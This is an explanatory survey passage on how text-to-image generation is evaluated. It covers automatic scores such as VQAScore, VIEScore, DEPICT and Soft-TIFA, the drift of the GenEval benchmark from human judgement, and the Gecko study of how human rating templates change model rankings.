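When researchers generated three to nine pictures for each prompt and kept the one with the highest VQAScore, average ratings for two image models rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

The prompts in GenAI-Bench are deliberately literal. The paper counts it as an advantage that they contain no "subjective (non-visual)" content, such as "a natural symbol of rebirth and renewal". Excluding such content is sensible if the aim is for raters to agree, and it probably contributed to the high α. It also means that the benchmark provides no evidence about how VQAScore handles symbols or grief.

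### VIEScore and grades with reasons

A judge model can also write out an assessment. Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *VIEScore*, gave a judge model rating instructions, the prompt and the picture, and had it write its reasons before giving marks from 0 to 10. Some marks concern how well the picture matches the prompt. Others concern how natural it looks and whether it has visible defects, and for these the judge sees only the picture. The method takes the lowest mark in each group and combines the two:

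overall score = √(lowest match mark × lowest quality mark)

A picture that scores 8 for matching its text, 9 for naturalness and 4 for defects gets √(8 × 4), or about 5.7. Taking the lowest mark stops strengths elsewhere from making up for a serious fault.

When GPT-4o judged how well images generated from text matched their prompts, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.50 with human ratings, the same as the correlation between different people. CLIPScore's correlation was −0.08. The result depended heavily on the judge model, since the smaller LLaVA reached only 0.18. The human ratings were also limited in reliability. Three people rated each image on a three-point scale, and their agreement (α) was about 0.4 across all the tasks in the collection.

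A written assessment suits a prompt about the evening after a funeral better than a set of questions. The judge could write that balloons and laughter don't fit the occasion, and a researcher could decide whether that criticism is fair. But the criticism may not be what caused the score, and a judge can describe things that aren't in the image.

### The 2025 comparison

Each of these papers introduced a score and found that it did better than earlier ones. Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) introduced no score of their own in *Evaluating the Evaluators*. They computed 12 scores for each of 2,400 pictures with existing human ratings, taken from a benchmark with eight kinds of prompt. The 12 included the quiz-based scores, VQAScore, CLIPScore, two scores that measure only image quality, and several trained on people's choices between pictures, such as ImageReward and HPS. The table gives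 Spearman's ρ for some of them. The last column shows the best of all 12, which for colour was DA Score, another question-based method.

| Kind of prompt | CLIPScore | ImageReward | TIFA | DSG | VQAScore | Best of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.282 | 0.580 | 0.684 | 0.599 | 0.678 | DA Score, 0.772 |
| Shape | 0.291 | 0.520 | 0.336 | 0.388 | 0.405 | ImageReward, 0.520 |
| Texture | 0.535 | 0.734 | 0.423 | 0.628 | 0.701 | ImageReward, 0.734 |
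| Position in 2D | 0.369 | 0.394 | 0.311 | 0.328 | 0.533 | VQAScore, 0.533 |
| Position in 3D | 0.315 | 0.401 | 0.195 | 0.427 | 0.339 | DSG, 0.427 |
| Other relations | 0.439 | 0.512 | 0.351 | 0.470 | 0.495 | HPS, 0.535 |
| Number | 0.223 | 0.484 | 0.526 | 0.469 | 0.473 | TIFA, 0.526 |
| Complex prompts | 0.276 | 0.424 | 0.519 | 0.411 | 0.638 | VQAScore, 0.638 |

Question-based scores came first in five categories, and scores trained on people's choices came first in three. CLIPScore never came first or second. Some of the leads are too small to matter. DSG's lead for position in 3D is about 0.01, and with an average of 300 pictures per category, a different sample could easily reverse it. VQAScore's lead of 0.12 on complex prompts is more convincing.

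The pictures came from image models based on early versions of Stable Diffusion, which often left out objects or mixed up colours. Newer models make fewer such errors, which matters because the question-based scores tended to cluster near 1.0. When most pictures score that high, the scores can still identify the bad ones but are little help in telling which of two good pictures is better.

### DEPICT

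TIFA's yes-or-no questions, DSG and several later methods rely on the assumption that the right answer to every question is "yes". *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, October 2026) calls this assumption "fixed-YES". It works for "a kitchen with a table" but not for "a kitchen with no people". The natural question for the second prompt is "are there people in the kitchen?", and a faithful picture loses points because the answer is "no". The method in *DEPICT* instead works out the expected answer from the prompt.

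A vision-language model first writes yes-or-no questions from the prompt. It then answers each question twice, once from the picture without the prompt and once from the prompt without the picture. Let p be the probability of "yes" from the picture and q the probability of "yes" from the prompt. If the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1, the agreement between the two answers is

a = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

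This is high when both answers are "yes" and also when both are "no". Each question gets the weight

w = |q − (1 − q)|

which is close to 1 when the prompt settles the answer firmly and 0 when it leaves the answer open. If the prompt doesn't indicate whether anyone sits opposite the empty chair, a question about it hardly counts. The weighted average of the agreements is the score for the parts. DEPICT then averages this with VQAScore's single question about the whole prompt, giving each half the same weight.

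Suppose the writer adds "with no balloons" to the funeral prompt, and the model answers only two questions, "is the chair empty?" and "are there balloons?". It assigns 98% probability to its answers from the prompt and 95% to its answers from the pictures. The chair is empty in both the dim room and the cheerful dinner, but only the dinner has balloons.

| | Dim room | Cheerful dinner |
|---|---|---|
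| Average probability of "yes" | (0.95 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.50 | (0.95 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.95 |
| Average agreement | (0.93 + 0.93) / 2 = 0.93 | (0.93 + 0.07) / 2 = 0.50 |

If the expected answer is always "yes", the picture with the forbidden balloons scores much higher. The agreement rule ranks the pictures correctly.

Ramos and colleagues tested DEPICT on five benchmarks with 11 vision-language models. GenAI-Bench, TIFA160 (the 160 prompts from the TIFA study) and RichHF-18K measure agreement with human ratings. The other two are Winoground and NegBench, the negation test by Alhamoud and colleagues. The results below all use Qwen3.5-27B, so only the scoring method differs. The first three columns give Spearman's ρ. Soft-TIFA, like the Gecko score, uses the probability of an answer instead of marking it right or wrong.

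| Method | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K | Winoground (group) | NegBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 | 44.5% | 34.7% |
| Soft-TIFA | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 64.8% | 19.1% |
| VQAScore | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 | 75.5% | 84.7% |
| DEPICT, parts only | 0.671 | 0.763 | 0.612 | 65.8% | 88.3% |
| DEPICT | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 | 74.5% | 86.9% |

The clearest improvement is on negation. Soft-TIFA and the parts of DEPICT use the same questions, but changing how the answers count raises accuracy from 19.1%, which is below chance, to 88.3%. VQAScore avoids this problem because its one question includes the word "no". DEPICT's gains over the best of the three older methods in each column are statistically significant on GenAI-Bench and NegBench, but its small gains on TIFA160 and RichHF-18K could be due to chance.

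Better vision-language models have made a larger difference than better scoring rules. Replacing VQAScore's original 2024 model with Qwen3.5-27B raises its correlation on GenAI-Bench by 0.145, from 0.553 to 0.698. Switching from VQAScore to DEPICT adds 0.022. Across all 11 models and five benchmarks, DEPICT was significantly better than the best older method in 23 of 55 comparisons and significantly worse in one. It takes about half a second per picture, five times as long as VQAScore. DynEval, which was trained on ratings, did better than DEPICT on TIFA160 when both used the same smaller model (0.802 against 0.691), but worse on the other two sets of ratings.

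Removing the weights lowers the parts score on GenAI-Bench only from 0.671 to 0.668, because prompts rarely leave a question open. The weights also wouldn't remove a question about the funeral. The prompt clearly answers "was there a funeral earlier?", so the question would get almost full weight, although the picture can't answer it. DEPICT's instructions for writing questions deal with this by forbidding any question about mood, atmosphere, intent or "what happened before or after". The model should instead ask about something visible that tests the same claim. It might ask whether there are black clothes in the room, but the prompt doesn't mention any, so this question would probably get a low weight. The funeral can then affect the DEPICT score mainly through the half that comes from VQAScore.

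The researchers acknowledge a risk in using one model for both answers. If the model tends to answer that any dining table has candles, it may do so for both the prompt and the picture when neither includes them, and the two mistakes count as agreement.

### Checking parts and judging the whole

Checking parts separately helps developers see what to work on. They might learn that an image model fails 40% of the questions about number, whereas an average VQAScore of 0.7 doesn't identify a specific weakness. The diagnosis is more reliable for a set of pictures than for a single picture. Cho and colleagues found that PaLI's answers put three image models in much the same order as people's answers did, although about a quarter of PaLI's individual answers differed from people's. In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) tested the diagnosis directly by having vision-language models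 check generated pictures for 27 specific kinds of failure. They conclude that current scores miss many of the finer errors.

Splitting a prompt into parts loses the connections between them. Ramos and colleagues measured this on Winoground's pairs of reordered captions. When the language model first broke the captions into atoms, as DSG does, 13% of the examples had identical questions for both captions, so no answers could tell them apart. When it wrote questions directly from the full caption, only 0.5% did. Much of the loss therefore comes from the way DSG splits a prompt, and a better question writer can avoid it.

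Some of the loss remains even with good questions. On GenAI-Bench, DEPICT's parts score and whole-prompt score ranked 19% of image pairs in opposite orders. On those pairs, the whole-prompt score agreed with people 53% of the time and the parts score 47%, so neither is clearly better. Their average agreed with people 60% of the time, because it follows whichever score shows the larger difference between the two images.

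Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the two kinds of score separate in *WeGenBench*. For one, they wrote nearly 18,000 yes-or-no questions, between 2 and 20 for each prompt. For the other, they trained a judge model on expert reviews to list the faults in the whole picture, deduct points and give a grade from 1 to 10. They warn that a picture can pass every question and still look unnatural or illogical as a whole. Averaging the two scores would give such a picture the same middling result as one with a few wrong colours. With separate scores, a researcher who sees a low grade for a picture that passed every question knows to look for a fault the questions didn't cover, such as balloons on the evening after a funeral.

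## How GenEval drifted away from human judgement

Developers need the same prompts and the same grader to compare this year's image model with last year's. GenEval, a benchmark from 2023, provides a fixed set of short prompts and a program that marks each picture right or wrong. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3, Qwen-Image and many other image models have used it as one of their main tests. But the program stayed the same while image models changed a great deal, and by 2025 it was marking many pictures wrong that people judged correct.

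### How GenEval grades a picture

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, filled templates with randomly chosen words to make 553 prompts in six categories.

| Category | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 80 | a photo of a backpack |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a baseball bat and a fork |
| Counting (2 to 4) | 80 | a photo of three apples |
| Colour | 94 | a photo of a blue carrot |
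| Position | 100 | a photo of a toothbrush below a pizza |
| Two objects, two colours | 100 | a photo of a white toilet and a red apple |

All the objects belong to the 80 types labelled in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Most object detectors are trained on COCO, including the one in GenEval. The detector draws a box around each object it finds, traces its outline and gives a confidence value. GenEval normally accepts an object at a confidence of 0.3 but requires 0.9 for counting, because the detector otherwise finds too many copies of the same thing. To check a colour, the program cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey and has CLIP choose among captions such as "a photo of a red apple". To check a position, it compares the centres of the two objects' boxes. A picture passes only if every element is right, and the final score is the average pass rate of the six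 categories.

The closest GenEval prompt to the funeral scene would be "a photo of a chair and a dining table". The dim room and the cheerful dinner should both pass it.

Ghosh and colleagues tested GenEval on 1,200 pictures, each rated by five people. Two image models had made 800 of them, and the rest came from a web collection. GenEval's verdicts matched people's 83% of the time, while pairs of people agreed 88% of the time. On the 860 pictures where all five people agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time. CLIPScore, with the best pass mark for each category, matched people 80% of the time overall and 87% of the time on those 860 pictures. GenEval's overall lead was small, but it was 22 percentage points ahead on counting and could report what was wrong with a picture. The researchers also noted that the detector had trouble with clip art and with overlapping objects of the same type.

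### The 2025 audit

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, checked the program against people again in December 2025. Eight image models drew all 553 prompts. Six of them also drew longer versions that a language model had written, since developers now often expand short prompts this way. Three people looked at each picture, which made 23,226 annotations in total. They answered separately whether the picture matched its prompt and whether the objects were well formed, so that a dog with two faces could still count as a dog. All three gave the same answer for 85.1% of the pictures. These are the results for the original short prompts:

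| Image model | Released | GenEval | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 2024 | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 2024 | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| Flux.1-dev | 2024 | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 2025 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
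| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2025 | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

Kamath and colleagues call this growing error "benchmark drift". The 17.7-point gap for Gemini is several times larger than the 2-to-3-point gains papers often report over earlier models. It also affects the order of the models, since GenEval ranked Gemini third and people ranked it first.

The benchmark had also become too easy. With the longer prompts, people judged between 94.8% and 96.7% of the pictures from Flux.1-dev and the three models released in 2025 to be correct. GenEval's scores for the same models ranged from 79.6 to 87.2 and reversed the human ranking for five of the six pairs of models. The human scores are too close together for their order to mean much, but a developer who saw only the GenEval scores would conclude that the models differed clearly and still had a lot of room to improve.

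### Why better image models widened the gap

Kamath and colleagues blame the detector's training. Dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel drew a recognizable dining table on its own, the detector labelled it a bench, so GenEval marked the picture wrong. Bagel also drew a toothbrush above a bus, as the prompt asked, but the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird. In COCO, toothbrushes are mostly in bathrooms or people's hands, while things in the sky are often birds. Other errors come from the geometry of the bounding boxes. A suitcase correctly placed under a table can fail because its box overlaps the table's too much.

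Part of the gap would have appeared even if the detector had been equally reliable on old and new pictures. Suppose that a grader gives the wrong verdict on 15% of correct pictures and on 15% of incorrect ones. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 42.5% of its pictures correct, the reported score would be

0.85 × 42.5 + 0.15 × 57.5 = 44.8

which is the score GenEval gave. The two types of error almost cancel out. For Gemini, with 93.1% correct, the same grader would report

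0.85 × 93.1 + 0.15 × 6.9 = 80.2

because there are few bad pictures left to pass by mistake. So a constant error rate could account for a gap of about 13 points. It can't account for all of Gemini's 17.7, or for the difference between Gemini and Qwen-Image, which had nearly the same human score but a gap of only 11.0. Gemini's pictures seem to suit the detector less well than Qwen-Image's do.

### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

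Kamath and colleagues replaced GenEval with a harder benchmark, GenEval 2. It has 800 prompts, 100 at each length from 3 to 10 atoms. Its vocabulary consists of 40 objects (half from outside COCO), 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns), 9 relations and the numbers two to seven. One ten-atom prompt is "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants".

People checked pictures for half of the prompts, atom by atom. In these December 2025 results, the best model, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, got 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. Most of this drop arises because every atom in a prompt must be right. If each atom had an independent 85.3% chance of success, a three-atom prompt would succeed 62% of the time, a ten-atom prompt 20%, and the average over all lengths would be 38%. But long prompts were harder than this calculation suggests.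 Without rewriting, Qwen-Image got 82.0% of atoms right. By the same calculation, it would succeed on 14% of ten-atom prompts, but it succeeded on only 2%. Models rarely got objects wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, for example, drew 99% of them correctly but got only about 70% of counts and positions right.

The new benchmark also has a new score, Soft-TIFA. Like TIFA, it asks a vision-language model about one element at a time, but it writes its questions from the same templates as the prompts, so it can't miss an atom. Like VQAScore, it uses the probability of the right answer. With N atoms and probabilities p₁ to p_N, it has two versions:

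arithmetic mean (AM) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

geometric mean (GM) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

AM estimates the share of atoms that are right. GM is meant to reflect whether the whole prompt is right, because one very low probability pulls the product down. Suppose that a picture satisfies nine of ten atoms, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 for each of those nine and 0.01 for the tenth. Then

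AM = (9 × 0.99 + 0.01) / 10 = 0.89

GM = (0.99⁹ × 0.01)^(1/10) = 0.63

A person would mark the whole prompt wrong and score it 0. GM is stricter than AM but still gives this picture most of the credit. The amount depends on how low the failed atom's probability is. If the tenth probability were one in a million, GM would fall to 0.25 while AM stayed at 0.89. The amount also depends on the prompt's length. One failure at 0.01 in a three-atom prompt gives a GM of 0.21. An average GM is therefore not the percentage of correct pictures, although papers often present it as prompt-level accuracy. Gemini's GM in December 2025 was 44.6 (on a scale of 0 to 100), while people judged 31.0% of its pictures fully correct.

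GM is better at ranking pictures than at estimating how many are correct. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the vision-language model, its AUROC against human verdicts was 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. The lead over VQAScore came mostly from pictures made with rewritten prompts. With the original prompts, GM scored 94.2% and VQAScore 93.5%, and when GPT-4o answered the questions, VQAScore was slightly ahead. Soft-TIFA also scored verbs such as "chasing" much lower than people did, with an average of 31.4 for Flux.1-dev and the three models from 2025, compared with 65.0 from people.

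The GenEval 2 evaluator also came out slightly ahead in an outside test on GenEval data. *DynEval* (2026) reports that its own judge, which has half as many parameters, came 2.48% behind it.

Switching from detectors to vision-language models doesn't prevent drift. Kamath and colleagues computed VQAScore with three versions of Qwen's vision-language model, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each version agreed well with people on pictures from image models older than itself and less well on pictures from newer ones. Newer image models may also make subtler mistakes, which would be harder for any judge to catch. Soft-TIFA's agreement with people fell less, perhaps because a question about one object is easier to answer in an unfamiliar picture than a question about the whole scene. Kamath and colleagues warn that it could still drift over a longer period.

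### Results from 2026

Developers still report scores on the original GenEval. *RAISE* (March 2026) gives an overall score of 0.94 as one of its main results. Like most of the highest-scoring systems of 2026, it generates a picture, checks it against the prompt and tries again. In *GEMS* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), one module splits the prompt into yes-or-no questions, and a vision-language model answers them from the picture. If any answer is "no", another module rewrites the prompt for the next attempt, up to five rounds.

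*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) instead turns the prompt into a fixed list of requirements, checks most of them with detectors and similar tools, and then either edits the picture or starts again. The other two systems in the table come from *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026), which averaged 2.62 image calls per prompt, and *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), which uses GPT-6 to direct an image model.

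| Date of result | System | Source | GenEval | GenEval 2 (GM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, one picture | Kamath and colleagues | 75.4 | 44.6 |
| March 2026 | Qwen-Image-2512, one picture | He and colleagues | 66 | 29.0 |
| March 2026 | Qwen-Image-2512 with GEMS | He and colleagues | 79 | 70.4 |
| 2026 | FLUX.2-Klein-9B, one picture | Mun and colleagues | 85.0 | 34.2 |
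| 2026 | FLUX.2-Klein-9B with EPIC | Mun and colleagues | 90.0 | 71.5 |
| October 2026 | Qwen-Image-2512 with an agent | *Look Back to Move Forward* | 98.4 | 84.3 |
| November 2026 | Nemotron with GPT-6 | *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* | 92.9 | 65.4 |

Repeated checking raises GenEval 2 scores far more than GenEval scores, partly because GenEval scores are already close to the maximum. It also gives the systems that use it an advantage on GenEval 2, because trying again until every atom passes aims at almost exactly what Soft-TIFA measures.

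Mun and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 recheck the 227 of EPIC's pictures that GenEval had marked wrong. It judged that 190 of them, or 83.7%, did satisfy their prompts, including all 16 in the two-object category and 32 of the 36 in the position category, but only 29 of the 41 in the colour category. The check relies on another model instead of people, and it didn't cover pictures that GenEval may have passed by mistake. However, it fits the human audit. GenEval failed 24.6% of Gemini's pictures and people failed 6.9%, so people must have accepted at least 72% of the pictures that GenEval failed.

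The choice of benchmark can reverse a comparison. In tests by Mun and colleagues, generating 32 pictures and keeping the best one scored 96.4 on GenEval, ahead of EPIC's 90.0, but on GenEval 2 it scored 41.6 and EPIC scored 71.5. Twenty-five volunteers also compared EPIC's pictures with those of four other methods on 200 prompts from DrawBench, an older and more varied collection. Counting ties as half, they judged EPIC's picture the better match in 54.1% of comparisons with a single unrefined picture, and none of the four differences was statistically significant. A system can double its GenEval 2 score without clearly improving on DrawBench's more varied prompts.

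GenEval 2 has become a training target, which could make its scores less informative. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping test prompts out of training. *UniEvo-VL* (September 2026) trains on 50,000 separate prompts and tests on the official 800. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, train on half of the 800 and test on the rest, with a second judge from another model family. In their November 2026 experiments, when a vision-language model that favoured sunsets corrected the prompts during training, two older training methods produced image models that put sunsets in more than 80% of their pictures. The researchers had to measure this separately, because no GenEval 2 question covers light or mood.

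*Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) stated in May that leading models had largely saturated basic prompt following. In October, *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) collected 801 literal prompts that these models still often fail, such as one for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. The best image model, Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement in 23.9% of the tasks scored, and GPT-Image-2.5 in 14.9%. GPT-6 Astra, which drew the pictures by writing code, reached 40.5%. Because *GenOlympiad* deliberately selects prompts that are hard for current models, its low scores don't mean that the models fail at simple requests.

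Grading such pictures is also difficult. On 117 of the hard questions, a vision-language model that answered directly agreed with people 68.4% of the time. Agreement rose to 91.5% when the program first marked the relevant objects with boxes or lines, had the model check the marks, and then did the counting or measuring itself. GenEval also used boxes but had no such check. The program skips a task when it can't place the marks reliably. This happens more often with weaker image models, so the models' scores don't all cover the same tasks.

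### What the templates leave out

Kamath and colleagues kept GenEval's templates because they make annotation and scoring straightforward. They add that templates avoid ambiguous prompts, such as one in an older benchmark about an aged wine that offers "a sensory feast of taste and smell". Raters would struggle to agree on whether a picture shows that. But people also ask for pictures that convey a taste, a mood or a memory, and GenEval 2 can't measure how well a model makes them.

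Its vocabulary couldn't express the funeral prompt either. It has chairs and candles but no table, no word for "empty" and no time of day. The closest prompt might be something like "a black chair behind two candles", which has five atoms. One model might draw the chair in a dark room with the candles burning low, and another might put the candles on a birthday cake. Both pictures could get full marks, and neither would be wrong, because a prompt made of random words has no intended mood. The AUROC of 94.5% was measured only on prompts of this kind.

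## What Gecko found about human ratings

Every test of a score in the previous sections compares the score with human ratings, even the test of *DynEval*, whose judge model learned from a larger model's answers instead. But researchers collect human ratings in several ways, and Gecko, a Google study, found that the method can change which image model ranks higher.

### Four ways to ask a rater

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, compared four rating templates, the forms that raters fill in. The last column of this table gives invented results for the image of the cheerful dinner, judged against the prompt "an empty chair at a table set for two, the evening after the funeral".

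| Template | What the rater does | Cheerful dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Grade | Grades how consistent the picture is with the prompt, from 1 to 5 | 2 out of 5 |
| Word by word | Marks each of the prompt's 14 words as aligned, not aligned or unsure | 13/14, with only "funeral" marked wrong |
| Questions | Answers DSG's yes-or-no questions about the picture | 6/6 |
| Side by side | Chooses which of two pictures is more consistent with the prompt | Loses to the dim room |

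Grading an image is quick, but each rater has to decide how many points to take off for a fault. In an example from the appendices of *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, three raters gave an imperfect picture of a raccoon holding a cat a 2, a 3 and a 4. Marking individual words in the prompt takes about 30 seconds longer and helps locate the fault, but if all words count equally, "funeral" matters no more than "a". When people answer questions about the image, the questions have the same gaps as when a vision-language model answers them. For "a church without a steeple", one question was whether the church has a steeple. Choosing between two images side by side avoids differences between strict and lenient raters, but it doesn't show whether either image is good.

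### How the template and the prompts changed the ranking

Wiles and colleagues used two sets of about 1,000 prompts each. For Gecko(R), they resampled prompts from ten existing collections to cover more skills and allow longer texts, up to 570 characters. For Gecko(S), they chose 12 skills, divided them into 36 sub-skills and had a language model write most of the prompts, which they then checked. The skills are:

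- **Attributes:** colour, number, shape, surface and style
- **Relations:** action, position and scale
- **Language:** complex wording and combinations of several objects and attributes
- **Other content:** written text and named things, such as landmarks and products

None of the skills concerns mood, symbolism or story.

The researchers generated images from the prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, its successor SDXL, and Google's Muse and Imagen. Forty raters gave about 108,000 answers in 2,675 hours. The researchers called one model better than another only if the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

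On Gecko(S), all four templates gave the same verdict for five of the six pairs of models. The exception was Muse and SDXL, where the side-by-side choices showed no significant difference and the other templates favoured Muse. On Gecko(R), the four templates did not fully agree on any pair:

| Pair | Word by word | Grade | Questions | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen, Muse | Muse | – | – | Imagen |
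| Imagen, SDXL | SDXL | SDXL | – | Imagen |
| Imagen, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion | Stable Diffusion | Imagen | Imagen |
| Muse, SDXL | – | SDXL | – | – |
| Muse, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | – | Muse | Muse | Muse |
| SDXL, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | – | SDXL | SDXL |

A dash means no significant difference. In the first three rows, the winner changes with the template. A developer comparing Imagen with Stable Diffusion 1.5 could have reported either as the better model, depending on the template they chose.

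Which model had the highest average also depended on the prompts. On all three templates that rate one picture at a time, SDXL had the highest average on Gecko(R) and Muse had the highest on Gecko(S). But SDXL's lead over Muse on Gecko(R) was significant only with grades.

Raters' uncertainty may explain some of the conflict. When marking words on Gecko(R), raters chose "unsure" 44% of the time for Imagen and 13% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both models generated images from the same prompts, so the prompts alone can't account for the difference.

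Raters agreed most closely when marking words, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.66 to 0.82 depending on the image model and prompt set. The ranges were 0.57 to 0.75 for questions, 0.36 to 0.78 for grades and 0.39 to 0.60 for side-by-side choices. Wiles and colleagues conclude that detailed templates are more reliable. However, α may be low for side-by-side choices partly because raters can only guess when two pictures are equally good. High agreement also doesn't guarantee a good measure, as the cheerful dinner's 6/6 shows.

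### Prompts that gave reliable ratings

Raters sometimes disagreed because of the prompts. They may not know what a bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, looks like, and people have different ideas of "a futuristic sculpture". Wiles and colleagues therefore kept only the prompts on which disagreement stayed below half the maximum for every image model and every single-picture template. This left 531 prompts from Gecko(R) and 725 from Gecko(S).

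With the reliable prompts from Gecko(S), all templates produced the same ranking of the models. With those from Gecko(R), some conflicts remained, though fewer than before. Agreement was also weaker for individual pictures than for averages. Across the reliable prompts, ratings of single pictures predicted the side-by-side choice only about 71% of the time.

Prompts with high agreement were short and specific, such as "a green boat" and "a star-shaped cookie". In Gecko(R), they averaged 54 characters, compared with 173 for prompts with high disagreement. One disputed prompt describes a prison cell with a view of the ocean and the word "freedom" painted on the glass. The raters may have disagreed about the lettering, the view or the meaning of the scene, but the ratings alone don't show which. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that the selection may remove meaningful prompts.

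### The Gecko score

The study also introduced an automatic score, which improves on TIFA in three ways. First, a language model marks the words in the prompt that a picture can show, and then writes a question for each, so it is less likely to skip part of a long prompt. Second, another model removes questions that the prompt doesn't support. Third, the score takes account of how strongly the vision-language model favours the right answer:

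Gecko = average over all questions of (right answer's score / sum of all answers' scores)

If the right answer scores 0.6 and the only alternative scores 0.2, the question contributes 0.75, whereas TIFA would give it a full point. The second change helped most on Gecko(R), where it raised the correlation with grades from 0.42 to 0.51. The filter is less necessary with better language models. It removed 13% of the questions written by PaLM-2 but only 2% of those written by the newer Gemini Flash.

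The table shows results on Gecko(R). The first column of figures gives Spearman's ρ between each score and people's grades, and the second gives the share of their side-by-side choices that the score predicted.

| Score | Models used | Grades | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | CLIP | 0.16 | 54.4% |
| TIFA | PaLM-2 and PaLI | 0.34 | 41.7% |
| DSG | PaLM-2 and PaLI | 0.47 | 49.6% |
| Gecko | PaLM-2 and PaLI | 0.55 | 62.1% |
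| Gecko | Gemini Flash | 0.58 | 72.2% |
| VQAScore | Gemini Flash | 0.54 | 73.1% |

The rating template also affects which score looks best. CLIP agrees with people's grades far less than TIFA and DSG do, but it agrees with their side-by-side choices more than either. CLIP scores lack a common scale across prompts, which doesn't matter when both images come from the same prompt. TIFA and DSG can give two images the same score even when people see a difference.

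### How researchers report ratings

Before Gecko, few papers described their human ratings well enough for anyone to check them. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 papers on image generation. Of the 20 that included human ratings, 18 gave the number of samples, 4 gave the number of ratings per sample, and none reported how well the raters agreed.

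Otani and colleagues proposed a standard protocol in which crowd workers grade each picture from 1 to 5, once for realism and once for its match with the text, using a form that explains each grade. In a trial with 200 pictures, α for the match rose from 0.07 with typical labels to 0.26 with this form. Screening the workers also helped. Those who had only a good approval record took 12 seconds per task and reached an α of 0.10, while workers with a "Master" rating from the crowdsourcing site took 25 seconds and reached 0.44. The researchers also found that the ranking of four image models could change by chance with fewer than about 100 prompts. They asked authors to publish their forms, pay and screening rules along with their results.

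Reporting has improved since then, though unevenly. *TerraVis* (2026) shows its rating form and reports agreement among three crowd workers per picture on whether the picture is consistent with how the world works. The α was 0.686 for everyday captions and 0.513 for the harder prompts of GenAI-Bench. *KnowVis* (2026) trained its raters on example pictures and calculated an α of 0.72 from their independent ratings, before anyone reviewed the disagreements. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026) released its benchmark while still collecting human ratings. Agreement among crowd workers also remains unpredictable. In *CROC* (2025), α ranged from −0.05 to 0.656 across 26 batches despite attention checks.

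*Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues, 2026) also matches the rating template to the skill being measured. The same six raters used several templates. For written text in a picture, agreement between raters (α) was 0.63 with a yes-or-no question, 0.81 with a grade and 0.89 when they checked each word. For visual defects, it rose from 0.39 with grades to 0.82 when raters painted over the faulty areas. But when the researchers used the painted areas to compare four image models, all four scored between 0.995 and 0.998 out of 1. An obvious fault such as a sixth finger covers few pixels, so it can have little effect on a score based on area even when raters agree closely.

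Eldesokey and colleagues kept a yes-or-no question for mood, such as whether a picture of an abandoned house conveys gloom. Mood ratings took more raters to settle than most others, and the researchers conclude that mood needs its own template.

### What disagreement means

Suppose two of three raters say a picture of a plain room at dusk conveys grief and the third says it doesn't. The third may have clicked without looking. The prompt may also be ambiguous, since "an empty chair at a table set for two" could mean that somebody sits in the other chair, and a rater who reads it that way may think the picture has failed. Or the third rater may have looked carefully, understood the prompt and seen no grief in the picture.

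*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions as noise that researchers should fix. When raters disagree because they have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, it treats the disagreement as information to record and analyse. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) describes a similar distinction and adds missing information to the causes of noise.

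Researchers can partly separate these causes. They can ask the same person again, because careless answers should change more than considered ones. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater regraded some pictures after six months, and most of the grades that changed moved by a single step. This is evidence of steady judgement, but from only one person. Researchers can also give raters information they lack. When Eldesokey and colleagues asked about landmarks, artistic styles and named characters or products, raters answered "unsure" 63% of the time. With three reference pictures beside the generated one, this fell to 2.5%. Disagreement that remains after both checks is more likely to reflect different interpretations.

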